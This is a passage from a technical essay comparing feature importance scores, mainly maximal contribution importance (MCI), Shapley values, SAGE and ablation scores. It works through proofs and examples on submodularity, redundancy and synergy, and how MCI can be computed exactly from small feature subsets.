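Weighting subsets by size also doesn't solve the problem of copies. Suppose Y = f1 XOR f2, and we add k copies of f1. Then f1 contributes only when added to {f2}, which is one of k + 1 subsets of size one. Even with all the weight on subsets of that size, f1 scores just 1/(k + 1), or 0.1 with nine copies. MCI gives f1 a score of 1 because it uses only the subset where f1 contributes most.

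### Retrained Shapley values, SAGE and SPVIM

The Shapley formula works with any ν, so several different scores are called Shapley values. Catav and colleagues compare MCI with a version we can call the retrained Shapley value. It approximates the Shapley value of the ideal ν, so it describes the data.

The Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM; Williamson and Feng, 2020) estimates the same quantity but adds confidence intervals. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman's main complaint about SPVIM is how much computation it requires. It fits models on a random sample of subsets of features, and accurate estimates require a number of subsets proportional to the number of observations, which can mean fitting thousands of models for a large dataset.

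SAGE applies the Shapley formula to a single trained model, so its values describe that model. In practice, it fills in missing features with values drawn from the whole population. When features are correlated, its results can therefore differ from those obtained by retraining, even for a perfect model.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, provides confidence intervals for a version of SAGE that accounts for correlations between features. In a simulation with 500 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs. But this version measures how well a set of features reproduces the model's predictions, not the outcome. If the model is wrong, the intervals can mislead about the disease even when they are accurate about the model. Gnasso doesn't regard the practical version of SAGE as a mistake, because drawing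 values from the whole population shows how the model's output would change if someone intervened on a feature, which is a different question.

### Should features share credit?

The first objection to Shapley values concerns one of their axioms, additivity. Kumar and colleagues, who focus mainly on explaining models, doubt that additivity means much for feature importance. They cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others. Without additivity, the Shapley value is no longer the only rule that satisfies the remaining axioms.

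Kumar and colleagues also give an example in which the model's output is the product of several independent features, each with an average of zero. For any single prediction, all the features get the same Shapley value, even if one feature is much larger than the rest. This is less of a problem when the aim is to explain data. If the outcome itself is such a product, no feature explains any variance until all the others are known, so it seems right to treat them equally. With ten features, each has a Shapley value of one tenth of the explained variance and an MCI equal to all of it.

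Verdinelli and Wasserman are concerned with data, and they raise several objections:

- Most subsets of features give poor predictions, so it's unclear why a feature's score should depend on how it performs in them.
- Importance need not add up to a total, especially when features interact.
- A Shapley value has no clear meaning on its own. An ablation score of 7.2 is the increase in error when the feature is removed, but a Shapley value of 7.2 is an average over thousands of different comparisons.
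- Correlation still distorts the score. If d features are identical, each gets 1/d of the credit, which is close to zero when d is large.

MCI avoids the second and fourth objections, at least for exact copies. It also does better on the third, because an MCI of 7.2 is the gain from adding the feature to a particular subset, which the researcher can name. But the first objection applies even more strongly to MCI, since the whole score may depend on one small subset that nobody would use for prediction.

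Verdinelli and Wasserman also propose their own axioms, and MCI does badly on them. The axioms require that a feature's importance not depend on how the features are related to each other, and that in a linear model it equal the squared coefficient. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 plus noise, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Both squared coefficients are 1, and the two features together explain a variance of 3. Each feature has an ablation score of 0.75, a Shapley value of 1.5 and an MCI of 2.25. MCI is the furthest from 1 because X1 alone also carries much of the information in X2.

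They recommend dividing the ablation score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In this example that gives 0.75/0.75 = 1, as they want. But for exact copies the formula gives 0/0, so it can't help the scientist in the case that motivated MCI.

Defenders of Shapley values see sharing credit as a way to solve the problem of correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Williamson and Feng, who point out that when two collinear features both predict the outcome, earlier measures such as the ablation score give both features zero. The Shapley value gives them equal positive scores. This is an improvement, but the scores still shrink as more correlated features are added.

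A stronger defence of Shapley values is that sharing is right when there is a fixed total to divide. Catav and colleagues accept that Shapley's axioms make sense for allocating costs. Suppose a hospital has a fixed sum to pay the laboratories whose measurements improve a diagnosis. If two laboratories supply identical measurements, the hospital can't pay each of them the full value. A researcher who wants to report the percentage of explained variance due to each feature also has a fixed total to divide, so MCI is of no use for either purpose.

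Even then, the result depends on what counts as a separate feature. If the two laboratories each get half and one submits its data again under another name, Kumar and colleagues' formula gives each of the three entries a third, so the laboratory that submitted twice gets two-thirds. Kumar and colleagues raise a similar concern about fairness audits, where a sensitive feature's score depends on whether the auditor also lists a perfectly correlated, non-sensitive one.

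Causal knowledge can settle some of these cases. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the only features were education and last year's salary, education would always come first and get credit for all 30 units of variance it explains alone. The result is still a weighted average of gains, so MCI remains an upper bound. But the scores depend on how much the researcher knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

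When a scientist is choosing which genes to test, I see no fixed total that the scores need to divide. She needs to know whether each gene carries a strong signal, and the number of similar genes on the chip should not affect the answer. The case for MCI is convincing here, although it doesn't show that taking the maximum is the best alternative to sharing credit.

### Recent work on correlated features

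Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, also argue that the right score depends on the goal. They designed their score to show which measurements carry a signal, even if other measurements carry it too. Their score describes the data rather than the fitted model, because they define it for the population and use the model only to estimate it.

The method first converts the correlated features into independent hidden factors. It then scores each factor by how much the expected outcome varies with it when the other factors are fixed. Finally, it assigns these scores back to the original features according to how strongly each feature changes with each factor.

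In one example, two features are identical, and the hidden factors are the shared signal and some unrelated noise. Each feature's score is then the entire explained variance, which is also its MCI. Each feature has an ablation score of zero and a Shapley value of half the explained variance.

This result depends on the choice of hidden factors, which Du and colleagues treat as part of the score's definition, so it is not clear independent support for MCI's treatment of copies. For normally distributed features and a linear outcome, their method recovers a classical decomposition whose scores add up to R². As the correlation between two features approaches 1, that decomposition gives each of them half the credit. The method can therefore either split credit between copies or give each copy full credit, and the researcher still has to decide which she wants.

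Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result about trained models. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful if it agrees with the importance scores of the model it describes.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete if it has no ties.

When features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. With two collinear features, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

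The problem is common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models, so that interchangeable features tie. Averaging removes the arbitrariness but not the dilution. In the earlier example of two identical genes, the weights would average to 1 each, so each gene would still get half of the total weight. MCI also produces a tie, but it gives both genes full credit.

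The theorem does not apply to scores computed from the ideal ν, because there is only one such ν for a given population and loss. MCI and the retrained Shapley value are not meant to be faithful to any particular model, and both allow ties. But with a finite sample, researchers must estimate ν, and estimates from two samples can still rank nearly tied genes differently.

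## What submodularity implies for both scores

MCI takes the largest of a feature's gains and the Shapley value averages them, so the difference between the two depends on how the gain changes as more features join the set. In the simplest case it only shrinks. A second thermometer in a room adds less than the first did, and a tenth adds almost nothing. An evaluation function is submodular if this holds for every feature:

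Δ(f, A) ≥ Δ(f, B) whenever A is a subset of B and f is in neither.

An equivalent definition compares whole sets:

ν(S) + ν(T) ≥ ν(S ∪ T) + ν(S ∩ T) for any two subsets S and T.

To get the first form from the second, let S be A with f added, and let T be B. Their union is B with f and their intersection is A, so the inequality becomes ν(A with f) + ν(B) ≥ ν(B with f) + ν(A), which rearranges to the first form. For the other direction, start with S ∩ T and T, and add the features of S that are missing from T to both, one at a time. The smaller set stays inside the larger one throughout, so by the first form each feature raises ν at least as much when added to the smaller set. The smaller set ends up as S and the larger one as S ∪ T, so adding up the gains gives ν(S) − ν(S ∩ T) ≥ ν(S ∪ T) − ν(T), which is the second form.

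*Submodularity in Statistics* (Johnson, Stine and Foster, 2015) adds a third version that is easier to check. It compares only sets that differ by a single feature, and requires that adding f never raises ν by more after another feature g has joined the set than it did before. This takes six comparisons with three features but about 50 million with 20, so in practice one needs some other reason to believe that ν is submodular.

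### The order of the four scores

The empty set is a subset of every other set, so under submodularity it is where a feature gains most. That makes MCI equal to the single-feature score:

MCI(f) = Δ(f, ∅) = ν({f}).

Catav and colleagues prove this in their preprint. Their proof uses only part of the assumption, namely that no feature adds more to a set than it is worth alone.

A feature gains least on the set of all the other features, which contains every set it could join, and this smallest gain is the ablation score. The Shapley value is a weighted average of all the gains, so it lies between the two extremes:

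ablation score ≤ Shapley value ≤ single-feature score = MCI.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and two tests for it are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Either test alone provides 0.531 bits of information about the disease, and the other then adds 0.211 bits. Each test has an ablation score of 0.211 and a Shapley value of 0.371, while its single-feature score and MCI are both 0.531.

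Under submodularity, computing MCI for 20 features requires 20 models instead of about a million. But submodularity also removes the reason for using MCI, since a much older and simpler score gives the same numbers. It doesn't simplify the Shapley value in the same way, because the Shapley value still depends on all the smaller gains.

If every gain grows instead of shrinking, the order reverses and MCI equals the ablation score, as in the AND/OR example. So MCI differs from both simple scores only when some gains grow and others shrink, as in the XOR example with a copy of f1.

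### Redundancy and synergy

When ν is mutual information, an identity shows what makes a gain grow or shrink. The gain from adding f to S is I(f; Y | S), the information f carries about the outcome beyond what S provides. Now consider the information that f carries about Y and S together. One can count the part about S first and then the part about Y, or the other way round, and the total must be the same:

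I(f; S) + I(f; Y | S) = I(f; Y) + I(f; S | Y).

Rearranging gives

I(f; Y | S) = I(f; Y) − I(f; S) + I(f; S | Y).

The first term on the right is the single-feature score. The second, I(f; S), is redundancy, the information that f shares with S. The third, I(f; S | Y), represents synergy and measures how much information f and S share once the outcome is known. In the XOR example, f1 and f2 are independent, but anyone who knows whether the coins matched can work out one from the other, and this dependence makes the pair informative about Y.

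MCI therefore looks for the context in which synergy exceeds redundancy by the most:

MCI(f) = I(f; Y) + max over S of [I(f; S | Y) − I(f; S)].

The maximum is never negative, because both terms are zero for the empty set. The table applies the identity to f1 in the two running examples, with values in bits.

| Outcome | f1 joins | Single-feature score | Redundancy | Synergy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
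| f1 XOR f2 | f2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f1 XOR f2 | A copy of f1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f1 AND (f2 OR f3) | f2 and f3 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.201 | 0.750 |
| f1 AND (f2 OR f3) | A copy of f1 | 0.549 | 1 | 0.451 | 0 |

The names of the two terms can be misleading. In the XOR example, the table lists a full bit of synergy between a feature and its copy, even though the two together reveal nothing that they don't reveal separately. This is because both terms also count information that the features share but that is unrelated to the outcome. Subtracting one term from the other cancels this information, so the difference is meaningful even where the separate terms are not.

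Researchers who select features have long used parts of this identity. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) lists 17 selection criteria published between 1992 and 2011. The oldest ranks features by I(f; Y) alone. A criterion from 1994 subtracts the redundancy between a candidate and each feature already selected, but it has no synergy term. Brown and colleagues warn that the usual advice to avoid highly correlated features is not strictly correct, because the synergy between two features can outweigh their redundancy even when they share a lot of information. After a large comparison, they preferred a criterion based on how much a candidate and each selected feature jointly reveal about the outcome, which accounts for synergy between pairs.

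### Features that are independent given the outcome

The two medical tests make independent errors. Among patients who have the disease, the result of one test therefore says nothing about the result of the other, and the same is true among patients who don't. If all the features are independent of one another given the outcome in this way, the synergy term is zero for every S. The gain is then

Δ(f, S) = I(f; Y) − I(f; S).

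A larger S shares at least as much information with f as a smaller one, so the gain from adding f cannot increase as S grows, which makes mutual information submodular.

Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove a more general version of this result. They wanted to choose where to put temperature sensors in a building, and their sensors are independent given the true temperatures. They note that the result also covers the Naive Bayes classifier, which assumes features are independent given the outcome. Their counterexample for the general case is XOR.

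Ordinary independence has the opposite effect to this condition. If the features are independent of one another in the whole population, redundancy is always zero and the gain is I(f; Y) + I(f; S | Y). This gain never decreases as S grows, so MCI equals the ablation score. The features are independent in the XOR example (without the copy) and in the AND/OR example.

### When the independence is only approximate

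Real features are rarely exactly independent given the outcome. Cheng, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization*, allow for some dependence. They study modalities, which are whole sources of data such as images, text or speech, but the mathematics is the same for single features. They assume that any two sets of features with no members in common share at most ε bits once the outcome is known:

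I(S; S′ | Y) ≤ ε.

Mutual information is then approximately submodular, in the sense that a feature's gain on a larger set exceeds its gain on a smaller one by at most ε. For MCI, this gives

I(f; Y) ≤ MCI(f) ≤ I(f; Y) + ε.

The lower limit needs no assumption, since the empty set is always one of the subsets. The upper limit follows from the identity, because redundancy can only reduce a gain and synergy can add at most ε.

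A researcher can use this result to judge a ranking based on single-feature scores. If one gene's score exceeds another's by more than ε, MCI must rank them in the same order, but it could reverse the order of genes whose scores are closer.

The XOR example reaches the upper limit. Both features have a single-feature score of 0, the dependence given the outcome is 1 bit, and MCI is 1. But MCI can also be at the lower limit when ε is large. If the two medical tests were exact copies, they would share 0.469 bits given the outcome, but the second would add nothing, so MCI would equal the single-feature score. A large ε therefore means only that MCI might be higher than the single-feature score.

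The assumption covers sets of every size, so checking pairs of features is not enough. Suppose three fair coins are tossed independently, and Y is 1 if an odd number land heads and 0 otherwise. Any two of the coins are independent given Y, so checking every pair would suggest that ε is zero. But two of the coins and Y together determine the third, so the true ε is at least 1 bit. Each coin has a single-feature score of 0 and an MCI of 1.

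For the Shapley value, Cheng and colleagues need a second assumption, that features also share at most ε bits when the outcome is not known: I(S; S′) ≤ ε. Redundancy and synergy then both lie between 0 and ε, so every gain is within ε of the single-feature score, and so is their average:

I(f; Y) − ε ≤ Shapley value ≤ I(f; Y) + ε.

The first assumption alone gives the upper limit but not the lower one. Suppose a hospital runs 100 tests like the two above, all with independent errors. Together they can provide at most 1 bit, the uncertainty about who has the disease, so each has a Shapley value of at most 0.01. The MCI of each test is still 0.531. The tests meet the first assumption with ε equal to zero, but they are highly redundant.

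Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to choose a limited number of data sources. If ν is submodular, a greedy algorithm that adds the source that increases ν the most at each step is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the value of the best set of q sources. Under Cheng and colleagues' assumption, this guarantee falls by at most qε. Das and Kempe (2018), in *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications*, instead measure the departure from submodularity with a ratio γ, which compares what features add one by one with what they add as a group. The greedy algorithm is then guaranteed to reach at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value.

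A ratio near 1 is favorable for feature selection but less informative about individual scores. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, a second has none, and the two have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. In a linear model, the first explains 0.250 of the variance and the pair explains 0.275, so γ is about 0.91. The second feature still has a single-feature score of 0 but an MCI of 0.025, so the single-feature score leaves out its entire contribution.

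### Why exact additivity is nearly impossible with two outcomes

If both of Cheng and colleagues' assumptions hold with ε equal to zero, each feature has the same gain on every set. Its ablation score, Shapley value, single-feature score and MCI are then all equal, and the scores of all the features add up to ν(F). Cheng and colleagues say both scores are easy to compute exactly in this case. But their paper concentrates on outcomes with two values, and for those the assumptions can hold with ε equal to zero only if at most one feature is informative.

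To see why, let p be the probability that Y = 1, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Take any event A that depends only on the feature f, such as "the first test is positive", and any event B that depends only on another feature g. Let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities of A when Y is 1 and 0, and define b₁ and b₀ in the same way for B. If f and g are independent given the outcome, then

P(A and B) = p·a₁b₁ + (1 − p)·a₀b₀,

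and subtracting P(A)P(B) leaves

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀).

If f and g are also independent in the whole population, the left side is zero, so either a₁ = a₀ or b₁ = b₀. If f carries some information about Y, then the probability of some event A depends on Y, so a₁ ≠ a₀. Then b₁ = b₀ for every event B, so g carries no information about Y.

Two informative tests both tend to be positive in sick patients and negative in healthy ones, so their results must be correlated.

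Exceptions are possible when the outcome has more than two values. If Y records the results of two coin tosses, which gives it four values, each toss contributes exactly 1 bit whether or not the other is known. The approximate result is also somewhat informative for binary outcomes, as long as the features are weak. If half the patients have a disease and two tests for it are each right 55% of the time, with independent errors, each test provides 0.0072 bits and the two share only 0.00007 bits, about a hundredth as much. At 90% accuracy, each test provides 0.531 bits and the two share 0.320, so an error of ε is no longer small compared with the scores.

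### A perfect predictor with many noisy proxies

The earlier example from Catav and colleagues, in which X1 equals the outcome and the other features each have a correlation of 0.5 with it, shows how far the two scores can diverge when ν is submodular. X1 has a standard normal distribution, and the other K − 1 features are noisy proxies for it:

Xᵢ = 0.5·X1 + √0.75·(independent standard normal noise).

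Before any features are known, the variance of Y is 1, so ν, the explained variance, runs from 0 to 1. Each proxy contributes a signal with variance 0.25 and noise with variance 0.75, and by the standard formula for combining normal measurements, m proxies reduce the remaining variance to

1 / (1 + m/3) = 3/(m + 3).

X1 removes all the remaining variance, so its gain when added to m proxies is also 3/(m + 3). This gain is 1 on the empty set and falls as m grows. A proxy added to m others gains 3/((m + 3)(m + 4)), which is 0.25 for the first proxy and also falls as m grows. If X1 is already in the set, a proxy gains nothing. No feature's gain increases as the set grows, so ν is submodular, which is why the MCI scores of 1 and 0.25 don't depend on K.

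In a random order, the number of proxies m that come before X1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to K − 1. The Shapley value of X1 is therefore the average of 3/(m + 3) over those values. With one proxy, this is (1 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.88. Each proxy gets an equal share of the rest.

| Number of features K | MCI of X1 | Shapley value of X1 | Ablation score of X1 | MCI of each proxy | Shapley value of each proxy |
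|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.009 |

With 100 features, the 99 proxies together get 89% of the credit, although none of them would be of any use to someone who had X1. The credit is justified in another sense, because averaging 99 noisy proxies removes most of the noise and, without X1, they together explain 97% of the variance. Catav and colleagues make this point to defend giving the proxies a positive score.

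The example is a good argument against reading Shapley values as the strength of a feature's relation to the outcome. It supports MCI in particular less strongly, because each feature's squared correlation with Y also gives 1 and 0.25.

### When gains grow

XOR clearly violates submodularity, though it may seem rare in real data. Linear relationships can also violate it when one feature is a suppressor variable, which makes another feature more useful when both are in the model. For example, a gene's reading might consist mostly of background noise from the measuring chip, while a control probe measures only that noise. The probe alone doesn't help predict the disease, but subtracting its value from the gene's reading reveals the signal.

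*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) gives a small example of this kind. In one version, x1 is pure noise, and x2 is a mixture of x1 and a weak signal that has a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome. A third feature, x3, has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome and separate noise. Together, x1 and x2 determine the outcome exactly.

| Feature | Variance explained alone | MCI |
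|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| x2 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| x3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The single-feature scores rank x3 first and x1 last, while MCI ranks x3 last by a wide margin. A greedy algorithm also does badly here, picking x3 and then x2, which together explain 5% of the variance, when x1 and x2 would have explained all of it.

For linear models, R² is submodular exactly when no feature acts as a suppressor for another, whatever else is in the model. This condition only restates submodularity in regression terms, because the gain in R² from adding a feature is the squared correlation between the outcome and the part of the feature that the others can't predict. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) derives the condition and calls it "rather strong".

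With two features one can see how strong it is. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with the outcome, and let ρ be their correlation with each other. Johnson and colleagues note that positively correlated features must have correlations with the outcome of the same sign, and negatively correlated features must have opposite signs. Working through the formula for R² shows that ρ must also not be too large:

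|ρ| ≤ 2|r₁r₂| / (r₁² + r₂²).

If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.1, the limit on ρ is 0.38. If ρ is instead 0.6, the weak feature explains 1% of the variance alone but adds 6.25% once the strong one is in the model. So a weak feature that is fairly closely correlated with a strong one is enough to break submodularity, and gene expression data probably contain many such pairs.

In the worst case, a feature may be useless until nearly all the others are known. Johnson and colleagues construct p features whose noise cancels only when all of them are added together. With enough noise, any model with fewer than p features has an R² near 0, while the full model has an R² of 1. A feature therefore has a high gain only when all the others are already in the model.

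Submodularity also depends on the choice of ν. If only 2% of patients have the disease, the two earlier tests with 90% accuracy and independent errors are still independent given the outcome.

| Evaluation function | Gain from the first test | Gain from the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Explained variance, as a share of the total | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy of the best guess | 0 | 0.0064 |

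After one positive result, the probability of disease is only 16%, so the best guess is still that the patient is healthy. After two, it is 62%, and the guess changes. The first test therefore adds nothing to accuracy. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information for making decisions need not be submodular, even in Naive Bayes models, and gives the same explanation, that it may take several observations to justify a different action. Explained variance behaves similarly here because most of the reduction in variance comes from the few patients with two positive results.

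Under mutual information, the tests have an MCI of 0.049 bits, equal to their single-feature score. Under explained variance, their MCI is 0.38, about three times their single-feature score. A researcher who relies on independence given the outcome to avoid the full computation must therefore use mutual information or justify the shortcut separately for any other ν.

### Single features and whole data sources

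Cheng and colleagues argue that approximate independence given the outcome is more plausible for whole data sources than for single features. An X-ray and a blood sample come from different instruments and are likely to have mostly unrelated errors. They consider the assumption quite restrictive for single features because it requires the data to approximately fit the Naive Bayes model.

Genes illustrate the problem. Two genes in the same pathway will usually stay correlated among patients who all have the disease, because the pathway is more active in some of them than in others. Age, diet and the mix of cells in the sample can add correlations that have little to do with the disease. The assumption applies only between data sources, so putting all the genes into one source hides this dependence. But the whole source then gets one score, which can't help a scientist decide which gene to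 test first.

Submodularity can hold even when features are dependent given the outcome. Cheng and colleagues' proof shows that a feature's gain still shrinks if enlarging the set adds at least as much redundancy as synergy. Correlated genes that carry much the same signal could easily meet this condition, but suppressors and interactions would not, and a dataset may well contain all of these. *Less is More* (2025), which is about finding the image regions that a model relies on, describes such a mixture. Some regions repeat evidence that others provide, while others become more useful in combination, so its method does not assume submodularity.

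Changing the features can make the Shapley value and MCI equal. For numerical outcomes, He, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Modality Selection in Multimodal Learning*, assume that the features, after suitable transformations, are jointly normal and that the best prediction is linear in them. They then rotate the features into uncorrelated components, as in principal component analysis. Each component adds the same amount of explained variance to any set of the others, so its Shapley value and MCI both equal its single-feature score.

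Unlike the additive case for binary outcomes, this case can have any number of informative components, but each is generally a mixture of all the original features. He et al. acknowledge that submodularity for the original features would require strong independence among them. In the proxy example, the rotation would mix X1 with its proxies, so the scores would no longer show that X1 alone predicts the outcome perfectly.

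## Exact computation from small subsets

Without submodularity, computing MCI for n features directly from the definition requires 2^n values of ν, which means training about 10^15 models for 50 features. Catav and colleagues note that computing the Shapley value is NP-complete, and they see no reason to expect MCI to be easier. A small example shows that no method can always find the exact scores efficiently without some further assumption about ν.

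### A hidden set

Let n be even, and let ν(S) = |S|/n for every subset S except a hidden set H of n/2 features, for which ν(H) = 1/2 + 1/(2n). This ν is a valid evaluation function because ν(H) is still less than the value of any set with one more feature.

Adding a feature in H increases the value by 3/(2n) when all other members of H are already in the subset. Every other increase is at most 1/n. The members of H therefore have an MCI of 3/(2n), and all other features have an MCI of 1/n.

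A researcher who has evaluated many subsets but not H has seen only values of exactly |S|/n, so H could be any set of n/2 features that she hasn't tried, or there could be no hidden set. To be certain of the scores, she may have to evaluate every set of that size. There are 184,756 of them with 20 features and about 1.3 × 10^14 with 50. Choosing subsets at random doesn't help much, since evaluating half of these sets gives her only an even chance of finding H.

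With 20 features, the hidden set raises its members' MCI by 50% but their Shapley values by less than one part in a million, because the Shapley average gives so little weight to any one subset.

Mutual information can produce such a ν, though with a much smaller bonus relative to the other gains. Suppose each feature is a bundle of random bits and the outcome has many independent parts. If one part is the XOR of one bit from each feature in a set T, it adds a bit only to subsets that contain all of T. If instead those bits always have an XOR of 0 and the outcome reveals them all, each feature in T adds one bit except the last one added, which adds nothing. Combining parts of both kinds over all the sets T that contain H can cancel the bonus everywhere except at H. Exact computation therefore needs an assumption even for mutual information, although in this construction the error from missing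 H would be tiny.

### Two ways to limit the size of a context

Catav and colleagues propose two assumptions for data with some synergy. They are motivated by genetics, where genes may work together but perhaps only interactions of two, three or four genes matter.

ν is k-size submodular if

ν(S) + ν(T) ≥ ν(S ∪ T) + ν(S ∩ T) for all S and T with at least k features each.

This is the ordinary submodular inequality, without the requirement that it hold for small sets.

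ν is soft k-size submodular if, for every feature f and every set T of more than k other features, there is a subset S of T with at most k features such that

Δ(f, S) ≥ Δ(f, T).

In words, adding f to a large set increases the value by no more than adding f to some small subset of that set does. Catav and colleagues write the soft condition in the same four-term form as the strict one, but it reduces to this inequality when f is not in T.

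Under either assumption, MCI is the largest gain over subsets of at most k features:

MCI(f) = max over S with |S| ≤ k of Δ(f, S).

This follows from the soft condition. Let T be the smallest context of f. T does not contain f, because adding f would then gain nothing and the empty set would be a smaller context. If T had more than k features, then by the soft condition, adding f to some subset of at most k features would gain at least as much. That subset would be a smaller context, contradicting the choice of T.

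The strict condition implies the soft one. Let T have more than k features, not including f, and choose any S inside T with exactly k features. Adding f to S gives a set of k + 1 features, so the strict inequality applies to that set and T. Their union is T with f and their intersection is S, which gives

ν(S with f) + ν(T) ≥ ν(T with f) + ν(S).

Rearranging the terms gives Δ(f, S) ≥ Δ(f, T). Catav and colleagues make a slip at this step of their proof by letting S have k or more features, because the soft condition allows at most k.

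An S with k − 1 features also works, since adding f brings it up to k. Under the strict condition, subsets of at most k − 1 features are therefore sufficient, which is slightly stronger than what Catav and colleagues claim. With k = 1, the strict condition is ordinary submodularity, and only the empty set is needed.

### How many models this saves

Computing the gain from adding a feature to a set of k others requires the value of a set of k + 1 features, so the table counts all subsets of up to k + 1 features. This count includes the empty set, which needs no model.

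| Features | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 | 6,196 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,276 | 20,876 | 251,176 | about 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | about 170 million | about 42 billion | about 10^301 |

The number of subsets to evaluate grows roughly as n^(k+1). Janssen and colleagues assumed the soft condition with k = 2 for a breast cancer dataset of 50 genes, because the exact calculation required too much computation. This reduced the number of subsets from about 10^15 to 20,876. The original dataset has 17,814 genes, however, and using all of them would require nearly a trillion models with k = 2, and about 159 million even with k = 1.

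### Why the strict version rules out XOR

Irrelevant features can make the strict condition fail even when the only synergy is among a few features. Suppose Y = f1 XOR f2, and all the other features, however many, are unrelated to Y, f1 and f2. Let S contain f1 and all the irrelevant features, and let T contain f2 and the same irrelevant features. Each set has n − 1 features and value 0. Their union has a value of 1 bit, and their intersection has value 0. The inequality would require 0 + 0 ≥ 1 + 0, so the strict condition fails for every k up to n − 1. It holds trivially at k = n, because only the full set has n features.

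The condition is a problem because it counts features regardless of what they are. Among other things, it requires that f2 stop raising f1's gain once the set contains any k − 1 other features. Two genes with a lasting synergy therefore violate it once the data include k − 1 irrelevant genes, even though Catav and colleagues wanted to allow for this kind of synergy.

The soft condition holds for the same data with k = 1. f1 adds one bit to any set that contains f2, and it adds just as much to {f2} alone. The same is true with f1 and f2 swapped, and the irrelevant features add nothing to any set. So only the soft version is of much use for data with interactions.

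### The soft version nearly assumes its conclusion

A feature's truncated score is its largest gain over subsets of at most k features. The soft condition holds exactly when the truncated score equals MCI for every feature, both in the full dataset and in every smaller dataset made by eliminating features.

One direction follows from the proof above, because the soft condition still holds after eliminating features. For the other direction, take a feature f and a set T of more than k other features, and eliminate every feature except f and those in T. If the truncated score is exact in this smaller dataset, some subset of T with at most k features gives f a gain at least as large as T does, which is the soft condition.

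The condition is slightly stronger than exactness in the full dataset alone. Let Y be the XOR of three fair coins, and suppose the data also contain the XOR of each pair of coins. Each coin and the XOR of the other two together determine Y, so k = 1 gives every feature its correct score of 1. If we remove the three pairwise features, determining Y takes all three coins, and the truncated scores fall to 0.

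So the soft condition doesn't explain why small subsets should be enough. A researcher who adopts it assumes almost exactly what she wants to conclude, and she can't confirm it from the models she trains. With k = 2, she trains models on up to three features. If Y is the XOR of four fair coins, all of these models predict Y no better than chance, and she would score every coin 0 instead of 1.

Training one more model, on all the features, can reveal some of these errors. By super-efficiency, the MCI scores of all the features must add up to at least ν(F). With the four coins, the truncated scores sum to 0 while ν(F) is 1, so some of them must be too low. But scores can pass this check and still be wrong, as in the example Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3).

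| k | Truncated score of f1 | Truncated score of f2 and of f3 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.646 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.156 | 0.967 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.250 |

The full set is worth 0.954 bits. The scores at k = 0 sum to less than this, which reveals the error. The scores at k = 1 pass the same check but are still wrong: f1 gets 0.656 instead of 0.75, and f2 and f3 are 38% too low. The ranking is correct in this case. In general, a truncated score never exceeds the exact score.

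Most researchers don't need exact equality. If every gain on a large set exceeds the best gain on its small subsets by at most ε, the same proof shows that the truncated score is at most ε too low. This condition is weaker than the assumption Cheng and colleagues make. For XOR, their assumption requires an ε of 1 bit, while this condition holds with k = 1 and ε = 0.

### What a limit on interactions has to mean

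Small models can't confirm the soft condition, so the justification has to come from knowledge of the subject. The condition holds, for example, if each feature has few partners, where g is a partner of f if adding g to some set raises the gain from f. Suppose f has at most d partners. Removing the non-partners from any set, one at a time, never lowers f's gain and leaves at most d features, so k = d is enough.

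Chen, Teng and Zhang (2018) prove a stronger form of this in *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity*. They call ν d-scopic submodular if, for any feature f and any S inside T, adding at most d suitable features of T to S makes f's marginal contribution at least as large as its marginal contribution to T. The soft condition is the special case in which S is empty. They prove that ν is d-scopic submodular if each feature has at most d partners.

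A small k can be enough even when features have many partners. In one of their examples, any two items are worth 1 and a single item is worth nothing. Similarly, any two of 50 features might reveal the outcome while no single feature carries any information about it. Each feature then has 49 partners but needs only one of them, so k = 1 is enough.

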